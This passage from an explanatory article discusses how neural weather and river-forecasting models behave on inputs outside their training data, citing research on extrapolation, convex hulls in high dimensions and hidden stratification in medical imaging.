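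Straight-line extrapolation can work well just beyond the training range. For example, saturated air holds about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. Four degrees beyond the training range, the true increase is 31%, while a straight line with the right starting slope gives 28%. But Watson points out that the slope of the extrapolation need not match the trend in the training data. He adds that such errors may barely affect scores for events just outside the training range, but would matter much more for events far beyond it.

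Katie Kang and colleagues found a different pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). As inputs became less familiar, the outputs of deep networks often drifted towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For squared error, that guess is the average of the target values in the training data. Kang and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed offsets determine more of the output. The two results are compatible because they concern different networks and different kinds of unfamiliar input.

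Neither result transfers directly to weather models, which have more complicated designs and take their own output as input. FourCastNet's behaviour looks more like the second pattern, since it weakened cyclones stronger than any in its training data. The "implicit cap" that Zhang and colleagues proposed would also fit, although muting explains much of the same evidence.

In later theoretical work, *Engression* (2023), Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen show that networks can extrapolate when random variation acts on the input before the system responds to it. Suppose the highest rainfall a gauge recorded is 50 mm, but the river basin sometimes received 60 mm on days with that reading. The floods on those days contain information about how the river responds to 60 mm. A network trained to predict the whole range of outcomes can use this information, while one trained to predict the average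 loses it. Shen and Meinshausen train with a generalisation of the CRPS, so learned weather ensembles might have a similar advantage, but whether the atmosphere meets their condition is unknown.

### What counts as outside the training data?

With one variable, a value is outside the training range if it is above the maximum or below the minimum. The usual extension to many variables is the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the training points. For two variables, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training points.

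With many variables, almost every new point lies outside the hull. Suppose a weather state consists of d independent variables, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A new state then lies about √d from the average. The distance each training state extends in the direction of the new one follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, however large d is, so the largest of 57,000 such distances is about 4.3. If √d is greater than that, no weighted average of the training states can reach the new state.

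This happens with only about 20 variables. With 100 variables, the new state is at a distance of 10, and it would take around 10²³ training states for one to extend that far. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun made the general point in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), finding that new images almost always lie outside the hull of standard image collections.

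GraphCast's 236 million numbers are strongly correlated, so they amount to far fewer independent variables, but almost certainly more than 20. By this definition, nearly all its forecasts are extrapolations, including the accurate ones on ordinary days. The convex hull therefore cannot be used to identify forecasts likely to fail.

A useful definition of "out-of-distribution" has to specify which quantities matter and which places to compare. The Dubai storm, for example, was a record for its region but well within the range of storms worldwide. Zhang and colleagues defined records by one variable at one place, while Sun and colleagues used the central pressure of cyclones across the tropics. Both describe their events as out-of-distribution, but a network that fails on one kind of event could succeed on the other.

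### Lessons for other learned systems

An average score can hide failures on rare cases in any field, if those cases are few and differ from the rest. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 for patients already treated with a chest drain, but only 0.77 for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The network had probably learned to recognise the drain, much as ACE2 learned to rely on carbon dioxide.

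Watson describes a similar pattern in a 2021 study of floods in India and Bangladesh. For each river basin, the researchers picked the most severe flood in five years of data and withheld from training every event that came within 30 cm of it or exceeded it. The model's median score was about as good on the withheld floods as on typical ones, but it did poorly on a few of the withheld floods.

Other systems trained with squared error to predict a single number also understate extremes when the input leaves the outcome uncertain. A network trained this way to estimate electricity demand a week ahead will understate the highest peaks for the same reason that GraphCast understates storms. Systems that output probabilities avoid this, but the problem returns if users look only at the most likely answer. For example, a diagnosis with a 10% chance of being right may never rank first, even when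 that probability is correct.

Similar cases from elsewhere can replace missing ones if the same process operates in both places and the inputs describe the relevant differences. In *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins* (2019), Frederik Kratzert and colleagues trained a river-forecasting network on some of 531 American river basins and tested it on others that had supplied no training data. Its median score was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for a conventional model calibrated separately on each basin's own records. Cases from elsewhere are less likely to help with X-rays, because hospitals use different machines and treat different patients, and the image may not show those differences.

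Weather forecasting also has advantages that many other fields lack. The same physical laws apply everywhere, and physics-based models provide an independent forecast when conditions are new to a learned model. Measurements from thousands of stations show within days whether a forecast was right, while a missed diagnosis may never be discovered. Storms also don't react to forecasts, unlike criminals, who change their methods to avoid fraud detectors. The known physics still applies in long climate simulations, but daily checks aren't possible, so Wikner and colleagues had to test their emulators against another model instead of the real atmosphere.
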